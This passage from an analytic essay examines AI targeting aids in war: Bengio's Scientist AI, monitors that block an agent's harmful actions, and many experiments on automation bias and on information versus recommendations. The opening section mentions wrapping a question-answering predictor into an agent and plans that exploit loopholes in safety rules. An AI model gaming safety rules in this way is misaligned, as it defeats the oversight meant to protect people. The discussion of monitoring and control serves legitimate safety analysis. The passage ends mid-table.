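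Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could turn their system into an agent. A program could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach a goal, act on each answer and feed back the results. Even asking the system directly for a plan could bring back some of the dangers they want to avoid, because a plan for a difficult goal may exploit loopholes in the safety rules.

Bengio and his co-authors also discuss forecasts that influence the events they predict. Suppose a government asks whether its neighbour will attack this week, and the system puts the chance at 90%. The government mobilises, and the neighbour notices and attacks first. A forecast of 5% might also have proved accurate, because neither country would have moved. If both forecasts would be accurate once the government had read them, accuracy alone can't determine which one the system should give. Bengio and his co-authors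 suggest asking what would happen if the answer had no influence on the world. That removes the circularity, but the government then gets a forecast for a situation in which nobody reads it.

Later work has tried to make the idea more rigorous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) requires that developers never select a predictor based on the effects of its answers, which rules out even choosing between versions by comparing their errors after release. The paper leaves open whether a dangerous predictor could appear partway through training. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding independent verification and operational controls around the predictor.

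Scientist AI is one of the best-known proposals for AI that only answers questions, but it has critics. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that it would run into the same alignment failures as agents and that the method for building it falls short in both theory and practice. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Yoshua Bengio, mentions the criticism that it may arrive too late to matter. He also reports that the biggest practical objection used to be that the world wants agents, but that Bengio now believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees.

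Most of this debate is about machines that might have their own goals, which is not the main worry about targeting software. A perfectly honest predictor would remove the danger of deliberate manipulation, but officers could still come to depend on it.

### Questions nobody asks

A system that only answers is of little use to people who don't know what to ask. Müller and colleagues observe that leaders deciding whether to go to war often can't specify beforehand what they want from an AI, beyond the right advice or analysis. The officer with 60 sites has a simpler task, but she won't ask when someone last checked a file unless she suspects it is old.

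She could set some questions in advance and have the system answer them for every site. Müller and his co-authors emphasise the role of "integrators", specialists who fit an AI system into an existing organisation and make sure its users can interpret and query it. Integrators could help officers draw up the list of questions. But ten questions about each of 60 sites produce 600 answers, which would take 100 minutes to read at ten seconds each. The list would also include only questions that someone had foreseen.

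Suppose cameras show children walking through the new gate every morning, and the officer has asked only about the date of the file. Under a strict answer-only rule, the system would not show her the children. The argument for AI that only answers can't justify this, because it is based on protecting her judgement, and she can't judge well without that fact. I think this objection defeats the strict rule, but not the distinction between giving her a fact and telling her what to do.

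Accurate recommendations could also save lives. Suppose officers working alone mistakenly hit a civilian building in 8% of strikes, and officers who follow a machine's recommendations do so in 5%. Over 1,000 strikes, officers working alone would hit 30 more civilian buildings.

Answers could preserve more of that improvement for some skills than for others. A machine that is better than people at telling a school from a barracks can pass on nearly all of this advantage by giving a probability. Answers would lose more of an advantage in planning, because a commander who knew every relevant fact about the town might still never think of sending the tank. The case for answers is therefore much stronger for identifying targets than for choosing manoeuvres.

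### Rivals who will not wait

An army that limits its AI to answering questions may face an opponent that doesn't. Branwen thinks military competition will gradually remove people from decisions, and cites signs that operational pressure was already leading the people who oversee US drones to approve decisions without real scrutiny.

Karnofsky answered a similar argument about advanced AI. He wrote that anyone willing to release an agent to win a race would probably ignore other safety advice too, so the remedy is security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. This remedy works better for companies inside one country than for armies at war, since neither army can police the other's software.

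A better reply is that removing people often saves little time. If a strike takes 12 hours to plan, including five minutes for an officer's review, skipping the review shortens the process by less than 1%. A five-minute review would take too long when a missile is seconds away, but many strikes on buildings are planned well in advance. Simpson's argument is harder to answer, because the rival in his scenario wins with better plans, and an army would not catch up by taking more care over its own decisions.

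### Positions between answering and recommending

The smallest change is to let the system give warnings without being asked. It could report any new fact that moves the probability by five percentage points or more. The new wall, which lowers the chance that the building is military by 30 points, would qualify. But a fact that lowers the chance from 99% to 96% would not, even though it cuts the break-even L from 99 to 24 and so reverses the right decision for an officer with an L of 50. Letting the officer set the threshold would therefore be sensible.

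A system could go further and list options without ranking them, such as striking tonight, holding fire or sending a drone first. The officer would still compare the options herself, but if the drone is missing from the list, she may never think of sending one. Evaluative AI develops this idea by adding the evidence for and against each option.

The system could also recommend an action only when someone asks. A commander could then make her own plan before hearing about the tank. This would protect her judgement less if asking became a habit, which seems likely for a tired officer who can ask with one click. The system could require her to enter an L first, so that the recommendation at least reflected her values.

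The last position is an asymmetric rule, under which a system may advise against force but never for it. It could display "hold fire" or "check again", but not "strike". One reason is that a wrongful strike is irreversible, while an officer who holds fire can often strike later. Another is that people who follow the system without thinking would then err mostly on the side of caution. Every attack would also have to begin with a person's decision.

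The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe has a similar structure. When an AI agent proposes an action, a separate Scientist AI estimates the probability that it would cause harm, and the system blocks the action if that probability is above a set limit. Bengio again presented such systems as monitors that reject dangerous inputs or outputs in a later talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*. The guardrail never proposes actions. Unlike the asymmetric rule, which let the officer overrule the advice to hold fire, it checks a machine's decisions and can stop them.

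The main weakness of the asymmetric rule is that the officer can also learn from the absence of an objection. Suppose that 54 of her 60 sites are military and six are not, and that the system objects to 95% of wrongful strikes and 10% of correct ones. On average it will object to about 11 sites, and only about half of those objections will be right, so she may learn to ignore them. Among the other 49 or so sites, the share that is military rises from 90% to 99.4%. An officer with an L of 20 would hold fire at 90%, but 99.4% is enough to justify a strike. She will soon notice that sites without an objection are nearly always military, and will then treat the lack of an objection much as she would a recommendation to strike.

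The rule also depends on holding fire being the safer mistake. If a missile crew in the building is about to fire on a city, holding fire may be the worse mistake, and a system that can only advise restraint would then be biased towards it. The rule makes most sense for attacks planned in advance on targets that pose no immediate threat, where waiting another day to look at the wall does little harm.

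## Experiments that compare information with recommendations

Since at least 1990, researchers have tested whether recommendations displace human judgement more than answers do. They give people the same task with different forms of advice, some of it wrong. The wrong advice is the most informative, because someone who follows correct advice makes the right choice whether or not she has thought about it.

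### Aircraft, ice and targets

In *Status or Recommendation* (1990), Crocoll and Coury had students identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. Some students worked unaided, while others got the machine's identification of the aircraft (its "status"), a recommendation, or both. Every kind of aid helped when it was correct, but when it was wrong, performance fell least among the students who had only the status.

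Pilots showed a similar pattern. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied icing, which is dangerous partly because ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for different responses. Twenty-seven pilots, in three groups of nine, each flew 20 simulated approaches. One group had no aid, one had a status display that described the icing, and one had a command display that showed the pilot how to respond. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than the group with no aid, especially with the command display. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that designers should prefer status displays unless they can count on a command display to be perfectly reliable.

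So a wrong answer did harm too, though less than a wrong instruction. The groups were small enough that one unusually good or bad pilot could noticeably shift an average.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman made this comparison in a military task in 2007. Eighteen people in a simulated command post chose which friendly unit should fire at which enemy target. One form of automation gave them information about the units. Three others gave increasingly narrow advice, from a full list of possible pairings to the single best one. The automation was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. People decided faster with correct automation than with no automation. When the 80% reliable automation was wrong, their accuracy fell further with all three kinds of advice than with information. At 60% reliability, errors in the information also reduced their accuracy.

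The full list did not protect people from wrong advice as well as the information did. This raises doubts about the FDA's older rule, which favoured a prioritised list of treatments over a single one.

A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments on degrees of automation, including these three. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. More automation went with better performance while the machine worked (+0.51) and worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34). Both correlations were stronger in the six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice of action, the second and third stages of automation, at +0.68 while the machine worked and −0.90 when it failed.

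Only two of the six experiments measured what happened after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weaker evidence against recommendations than it looks. A breakdown also differs from a wrong recommendation, because an officer whose screen goes blank knows the system has failed, while an officer who reads "strike" beside a school may not. The individual experiments are better evidence about wrong advice than the pooled figure is.

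### Calls to a crisis line

Advisory framing is how a system presents its advice, for example as a description of the situation or as an instruction to act. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) came close to isolating the effect of this framing. In the experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was white or African-American, and whether the summary presented him as Muslim.

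One group had no AI. The other four groups saw the output of a language model, GPT-2, which the researchers had trained in two versions. The biased version suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, and the unbiased version did not. Some participants saw the output as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a message that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence.

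Without AI, neither clinicians nor lay people called the police significantly more often for African-American or Muslim men. With biased recommendations, the odds that a clinician called the police were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a white man, and 1.49 times as high for a Muslim man as for one whose religion the summary did not mention. For lay people, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. At a ratio of 1.54, a clinician who called the police for 40% of white men would call them for about 51% of African-American men. With biased flags, none of the ratios differed significantly from 1.

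Adam and colleagues also measured how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that people did so:

| | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Lay people | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

These figures are firmer evidence than the racial gap because their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. For clinicians using the biased model, the interval is 1.81 to 4.40 for recommendations and 0.57 to 1.33 for flags. The intervals for the racial gap overlap, at 1.06 to 2.25 for recommendations and 0.76 to 1.65 for flags.

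Flags protected lay people mainly because lay people ignored them, even when they came from the unbiased model. Clinicians did better, making some use of the unbiased model's flags and none of the biased model's, possibly because the biased model flagged so many calls that it seemed unreasonable to them. This is the best evidence that experts given a description can use what is helpful and ignore the rest, though it comes from a single experiment.

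The flag was almost a recommendation, because the instructions tied the risk of violence directly to calling the police, yet the change of wording still made a large difference. Part of that difference may have arisen because, when the model's output favoured medical help, people in the recommendation groups read an explicit suggestion while people in the flag groups saw nothing. Adam and colleagues also had no record of which men were dangerous, so they measured whether decisions were even-handed, not whether they were correct.

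### Newer trials in medicine

Two later trials with doctors are less favourable to information. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of badly injured patients. For each patient, the clinicians had limited time to decide whether to give a blood transfusion and whether to call for neurosurgery. They had no AI in some cases, a display that summarised the findings and marked abnormal ones in others, and the same display with a recommendation at the end in the rest. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors, and made 75% of its recommendations correct (306 of 408).

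Clinicians were more likely to be right with information and recommendations than with no AI (odds ratio 1.80). Information alone had an odds ratio of 1.26, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two displays was not significant either, so the trial doesn't establish that adding recommendations to information improves accuracy. It only shows that adding them did no detectable harm, even though a quarter of them were wrong.

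It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the recommendations. They appeared only after the case description had ended, and in 134 of the 408 decisions the clinician had already answered and moved on. The displays in the two conditions were identical until the description ended, but final answers that clinicians chose before then were right 64% of the time in the recommendation condition and 55% with information alone. Clinicians switched from a wrong answer to a right one only 15 times after seeing a correct recommendation. The recommendation also appeared with a risk estimate, which answers a question rather than recommending an action, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

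One surgeon objected that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data". An officer who is given somebody else's L has the same problem.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with 228 critical care physicians. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and doctors treating it have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure. Each physician was given up to six difficult cases, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per case. Five experts had rated every treatment beforehand. Each physician saw one type of advice and handled one case without any.

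| Advice | Choices that the experts rated best | Expected result of always following the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The AI did worse than the physicians on these cases, yet physicians who saw its single recommendation made the best choices. Their advantage was statistically significant over physicians who were shown which options to avoid, but not over unaided physicians, so the trial doesn't show that poor advice improves decisions.

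The physicians who saw one treatment did follow the AI more than they should have. They chose the treatment it named in 26.8% of decisions, against 8.0% without AI, and the increase did not differ significantly when the advice was poor. But many others picked a treatment one step away, for instance by accepting the recommended fluids and changing the drugs. When the advice was poor, these neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be among the best than treatments further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation, and suspect that a single simple suggestion leaves people more attention for the patient.

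When an AI listed treatments to avoid, physicians sometimes rejected a good treatment because it was on the list. When the warnings were poor, physicians chose a listed treatment in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without AI. A rule that lets a targeting system advise only against strikes may still prevent wrongful strikes, but people can defer to a warning as uncritically as to an instruction.

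Neither trial overturns the older finding that a wrong instruction does more damage than wrong information. Mastrianni and colleagues added recommendations to information, and Sivaraman and colleagues had no group that received only information. But the sepsis trial does undermine the broader idea that people always decide better when advice is less directive.

The type of decision may explain much of the disagreement with Adam and colleagues. Participants in their crisis-line experiment had two choices, so anyone who followed bad advice made the wrong one. A physician treating sepsis could start from bad advice and improve it. Approving a strike is more like the crisis-line decision, at least when the screen offers only "strike" and "hold fire". Planning how to take a bridge is more like treating sepsis, because a commander can keep the recommended route and change the units.

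Neither of these trials used a chatbot. Trials of language models in medicine have mostly compared doctors who have a model's help with doctors who don't. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda, a healthcare provider in Kenya. Clinicians with a language model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the model said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

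*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises reviews from 2026 which found that clinicians with language models did better on average than unaided clinicians on several measures of diagnosis, but that results varied widely and the risk of bias was substantial. These reviews don't show which form of advice is better. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, and suggests that future experiments could vary the form of that advice, for example by giving an explicit recommendation or a calibrated probability.

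### Break-even reliability

Advice can help people overall even if they sometimes follow it into a mistake. Suppose that people decide correctly with probability h unaided, a1 after correct advice and a0 after wrong advice, and that a share r of the advice is correct. With advice, they are right with probability

r × a1 + (1 − r) × a0

This is greater than h when

r > (h − a0) / (a1 − a0)

The right-hand side is the break-even reliability, the share of correct recommendations above which advice improves people's decisions on average. Suppose an officer classifies 80% of buildings correctly on her own, 95% after a correct recommendation and 45% after a wrong one. The break-even reliability is then (0.80 − 0.45) / (0.95 − 0.45), or 70%. An officer who is right 90% of the time on her own, with the same 95% and 45% accuracy after advice, needs a machine that is right more than 90% of the time.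 If wrong advice did no harm (a0 = h), any amount of correct advice would help.

The formula compares recommendations with no help, but an army choosing a system also has to compare recommendations with information. Suppose the same officer is right 90% of the time after correct information and 65% of the time after wrong information. These invented numbers follow the pattern in the older experiments, where wrong information did less damage than wrong recommendations.

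| Share of output that is correct | Unaided | With information | With recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 80% | 77.5% | 70% |
| 60% | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 70% | 80% | 82.5% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| 90% | 80% | 87.5% | 90% |

Information starts to help when the machine is right 60% of the time and recommendations when it is right 70% of the time, but recommendations become the better choice only above 80%. A machine that recommends actions and is right 75% of the time would pass a test against unaided officers, but it would still be the wrong machine to buy if the same data could supply good information.

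In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The published counts imply that physicians ended up right 89.6% of the time when the model was right and 33.7% of the time when it was wrong. Applied to this trial, the same formula gives a break-even reliability of about 66%, well below the model's 87.5%. The questions covered both diagnoses and treatments, so the break-even figure describes a mixture of answers and recommendations.

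But 66% is probably too high, because the formula counts mistakes the physicians would have made anyway as harm from the model. Before seeing any advice, physicians were right on 73% of the decisions where the model was right and only 52% of those where it was wrong, so they and the model tended to get the same questions wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy to 34% from 52%, not from 71%, while correct advice raised it from 73% to 90%. If the model's errors stayed concentrated on hard questions, its advice would do more good than harm as long as it was right more than about 53% of the time. A model that made its mistakes on easy questions would have to be right more often, because its wrong advice would lead physicians away from answers they already had right.

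The trial also suggests that showing evidence does not always keep people thinking. In 48 decisions, a physician was right before the model gave a wrong answer. Physicians abandoned the right answer in 2 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the model, and in 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

### What an average hides

Break-even reliability treats all errors as equally bad, but an officer with a high L considers a wrongful strike worse than a missed target. Suppose unaided officers make 200 errors over 1,000 buildings, missing 180 military targets and wrongly striking 20 civilian buildings. With recommendations that are right 80% of the time, they make 150 errors, of which 100 are missed targets and 50 are wrongful strikes. If a wrongful strike counts as much as five missed targets, the weighted total rises from 280 to 350. The recommendations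 raise accuracy from 80% to 85% but make the outcome worse for anyone with an L above about 2.7. A useful trial therefore has to report the two kinds of error separately.

Errors can also repeatedly affect the same groups. The biased model on the crisis line steered police towards African-American and Muslim men in particular, and an overall accuracy figure would not have shown this.

Sharing one system among many users causes a related problem. Suppose three officers review each building independently and go with the majority. If each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, because one officer's mistake is often outvoted. Now suppose all three see the same recommendation and react to it like the officer in the first example. After a wrong recommendation, each is right only 45% of the time and the majority only 42.5%. Recommendations must therefore be right about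 83% of the time for the group to break even, compared with 70% for a single officer. The army loses part of the benefit of better advice because the second and third opinions add less. Similarly, one faulty update could mislead twenty commanders at different headquarters at once, whereas without the system they would make different mistakes on different nights.

A system's reliability can also vary with the cases it handles. Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues tested the sepsis system on the records of 6,928 patients, using a score that combined survival with changes in the severity of the illness. Overall, following the AI scored 2.97 points better than the original doctors' treatment. Among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, where doctors were most likely to want help, it scored 2.98 points worse. That shortfall was not statistically significant on its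 own, but the decline relative to other patients was.

War is likely to produce the same decline, because the enemy adapts. If the accuracy of the officer's machine falls from 90% to 60%, her screen may not show it. If she follows the machine as readily as before, her own accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, below the 80% she would manage alone.

### From students to commanders

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students as participants, but the analysts found no sign that experts avoided the harms of automation. Similarly, in the crisis-line experiment, biased recommendations influenced clinicians almost as strongly as lay people, though the two groups differed more in how they used flags.

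*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy. They then usually received an opinion, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The AI identified the aircraft but never recommended an action, so the experiment did not compare answers with recommendations.

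Military education may explain the difference, as the researchers suggest, but there are other possible explanations. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had had three more years of experience with AI. The cadets also did much better in practice rounds, with 77% correct against the public's 52%, although the researchers adjusted for this.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and members of the public did so in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, about the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so it seems to include many where the cadet had already given the AI's answer and had no reason to switch.

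The cadets were in a very different position from a commander. They worked alone, classifying shapes for a few bonus points in a course, while a commander has a staff, usually more time, and responsibility for whoever is in the building. These differences could make the commander more careful with a machine's advice, or more inclined to accept it because her staff seems to have checked it already.

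Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict performance in complex workplaces. In a reply to Kaber, a fellow researcher, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce in advance. They prefer to study such workplaces directly and draw design principles from what they find. Their argument is a good reason not to apply a laboratory threshold of 66% or 70% in a headquarters. It is a weaker reason to ignore the direction of the results, since wrong commands hurt performance more than wrong information did, both for students identifying aircraft and for trained pilots landing them.

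An army could measure these numbers for its own officers by planting wrong recommendations in exercises. To estimate a0 to within about 10 percentage points, it would need roughly 100 decisions made after wrong advice. If the machine is right 90% of the time, that means about 1,000 decisions in all. The army could plant errors more often to save time, but officers who notice that the machine is frequently wrong will start to treat it differently from the one they will use in war.

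## Why people follow wrong advice and reject right advice

An officer may approve a wrong strike because she never looked at the photographs, or because she looked, saw the new wall, and decided that the machine must be right. Making her look would prevent the first mistake but not the second. People may also follow wrong advice because they stay close to the first answer they see, have too much else to do, or feel that someone else shares the responsibility. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a "cognitive heuristic account" of automation bias, in which following the machine is a mental shortcut, from an "overtrust account". Few experiments isolate a single cause, but some can rule one out.

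### Looking less

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the details, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning to cockpit designers. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and displayed instructions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always right. In 100 events, the aid missed six and gave six wrong instructions.

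Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Still, the aid raised the overall number of correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100.

Too much trust can't be the whole explanation, because these students underrated the aid. It was right 94% of the time, but they estimated about 82% and still relied on it much of the time instead of looking for themselves. Trust may have played some part, since those who believed most strongly that the aid improved their accuracy made more errors.

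### Trusting a machine that guesses

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each. Symbols marked four of the images as enemies and the other four as civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, so looking at it again could not help participants identify it. They classified it as enemy or civilian, received a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

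After a reminder that mistakes could kill children, each participant did this 12 times and never learned which answers were right. The robot told participants that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs. Its opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant half of the time.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
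| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or spare when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, people kept about 98% of their answers. Averaged over agreement and disagreement, random advice therefore lowered accuracy from 72% to about 63% in the first experiment, and from 65% to about 53%, close to chance, in the second. The robot's appearance mattered little. People changed 65.1% of their answers when a machine disagreed through a text box, and 67.9% when a talking humanoid disagreed.

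The symbol had gone, so participants couldn't have neglected the evidence. They seem to have trusted the robot's ability. Those who rated it as more intelligent changed their answers more often, and in the second experiment people rated its skill at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Deferring to a good adviser would have been sensible. If someone who is right 72% of the time disagrees with an adviser who is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the adviser is right in about 78% of such disagreements. The participants' mistake was assuming, without any evidence, that the robot was a good adviser.

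The experiment shows how willing people are to defer when they are unsure. It doesn't show how much harm a real targeting system would do, because a system that had passed any serious test would be right more often than chance. Holbrook and colleagues also note that their task doesn't resemble military procedures and wasn't particularly stressful.

A record of success can increase over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An army that improves its software should therefore expect officers to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

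### The first answer

People often anchor on the first answer they see and adjust too little from it. The physicians treating sepsis did this when they rejected the AI's treatment but chose one close to it. In the drone task, the first answer was the participant's own, and confident participants were more likely to keep it. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had started out 66% confident on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it. Asking an officer for her own judgement first may therefore protect her from wrong advice when she has good grounds for that judgement, but do little when she is guessing.

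### Aircraft and knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Sweden. Participants identified an aircraft and then decided whether to change their answer after advice, the same task that West Point cadets later performed. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

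Horowitz and Kahn also combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. Participants with the lowest score had an estimated 20% chance of switching after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with a moderate score and fell to 16% for those with the highest. They explain the curve with a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

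The curve fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because a switch isn't necessarily an error. People at the top might have rejected more wrong advice, more right advice, or both. There is also little evidence about them, since only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

Participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. Workload is one possible reason, but some of those rounds also completely hid one of the aircraft's three identifying features, which left people with less evidence of their own. The FAA's laboratory findings are better evidence about workload. They showed that people became worse at monitoring a machine when they had other tasks.

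### Advice about right and wrong

Advice can also change people's values. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023). ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Each participant, a US resident, read one of these answers and then judged one of two dilemmas. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge.

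People found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it. In the bridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority's judgement. Telling people that a chatbot had written the advice made almost no difference. Yet 80% thought they would have reached the same judgement without the advice.

The effect may be smaller than it looks. Krügel and his co-authors recruited 1,851 people but, following a preregistered plan, analysed only the 767 who correctly identified the adviser and the advice. People who remember advice may also take it more seriously.

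A larger follow-up with 1,925 participants, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert advice did. ChatGPT had less influence on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

If officers react the same way, asking them to supply their own L won't fully protect their judgement. An officer who discusses a strike with a chatbot first may lower her L from 20 to 5 and believe it was always 5. More consistent advice wouldn't solve this, because it would push every user in the same direction. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025), ChatGPT's advice on the two best-known dilemmas has already shifted from one version to the next towards saving the greater number.

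Some people say they resist AI advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant mentioned following the machine blindly. But most of Krügel's participants also thought that the advice had made no difference, so such statements are weak evidence that people decide independently.

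### Training, expertise and accountability

In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students different training for the flight simulator. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Students told to check every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Those who learned about the typical errors people make with automation, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. No form of training reduced the number of events that students overlooked when the aid was silent, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect on either kind of error.

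The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness is enough, because the bias also has causes in the system's design and the setting where people use it. Skitka's results support their doubt, since even the students who had learned about the bias followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

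Expertise seems to help more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work, and three others with suitable experts found much weaker evidence of it. But biased recommendations still influenced the clinicians on the crisis line, who were also experts.

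The cadets at West Point paid more attention than the public to how well their adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The public switched in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases, respectively. Paying attention to testing is a useful habit in an officer, provided that the description is accurate.

Imposing accountability on people may not change how they use automated advice. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through simulated flights and imposed accountability on some of them, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors. Both findings are correlations, so careful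 people may simply be more inclined to feel responsible. Pilots also sometimes "remembered" seeing cues that had never appeared. An officer who honestly recalls checking the photographs may therefore be wrong, and an investigator would do better to consult a log of what she opened.

### Rejecting right advice

In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down the civilian airliner Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Under-reliance can therefore be as deadly as over-reliance. An officer who ignores a system's correct warning that a building is a school kills the same people as one who follows a wrong recommendation to strike it.

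Trust in a machine drops quickly after a failure and recovers slowly, according to *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on human-AI teams. People's confidence in their own judgment also affects whether they follow advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about one percentage point less likely to switch their answer after AI advice for each extra correct answer they gave in the five practice rounds. This can be sensible, because skilled people need less help, but it also makes them more likely to reject correct advice.

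Training people to follow wrong advice less often can lead them to reject right advice more often, and vice versa. Suppose a machine classifies 90 of 100 buildings correctly, and a new training course warns officers against trusting it. If they then reject five more of its ten wrong answers but also eight more of its right ones, they make three more mistakes than before. The course would still look successful to a trainer who counted only the rejected wrong answers.

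### Worse than the machine alone

Both errors help explain why adding a person to a machine often lowers performance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). This loss appeared in tasks where people chose between set options (g = −0.27), while tasks where they created something showed a gain that could be due to chance (g = 0.19).

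The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
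| --- | --- | --- | --- |
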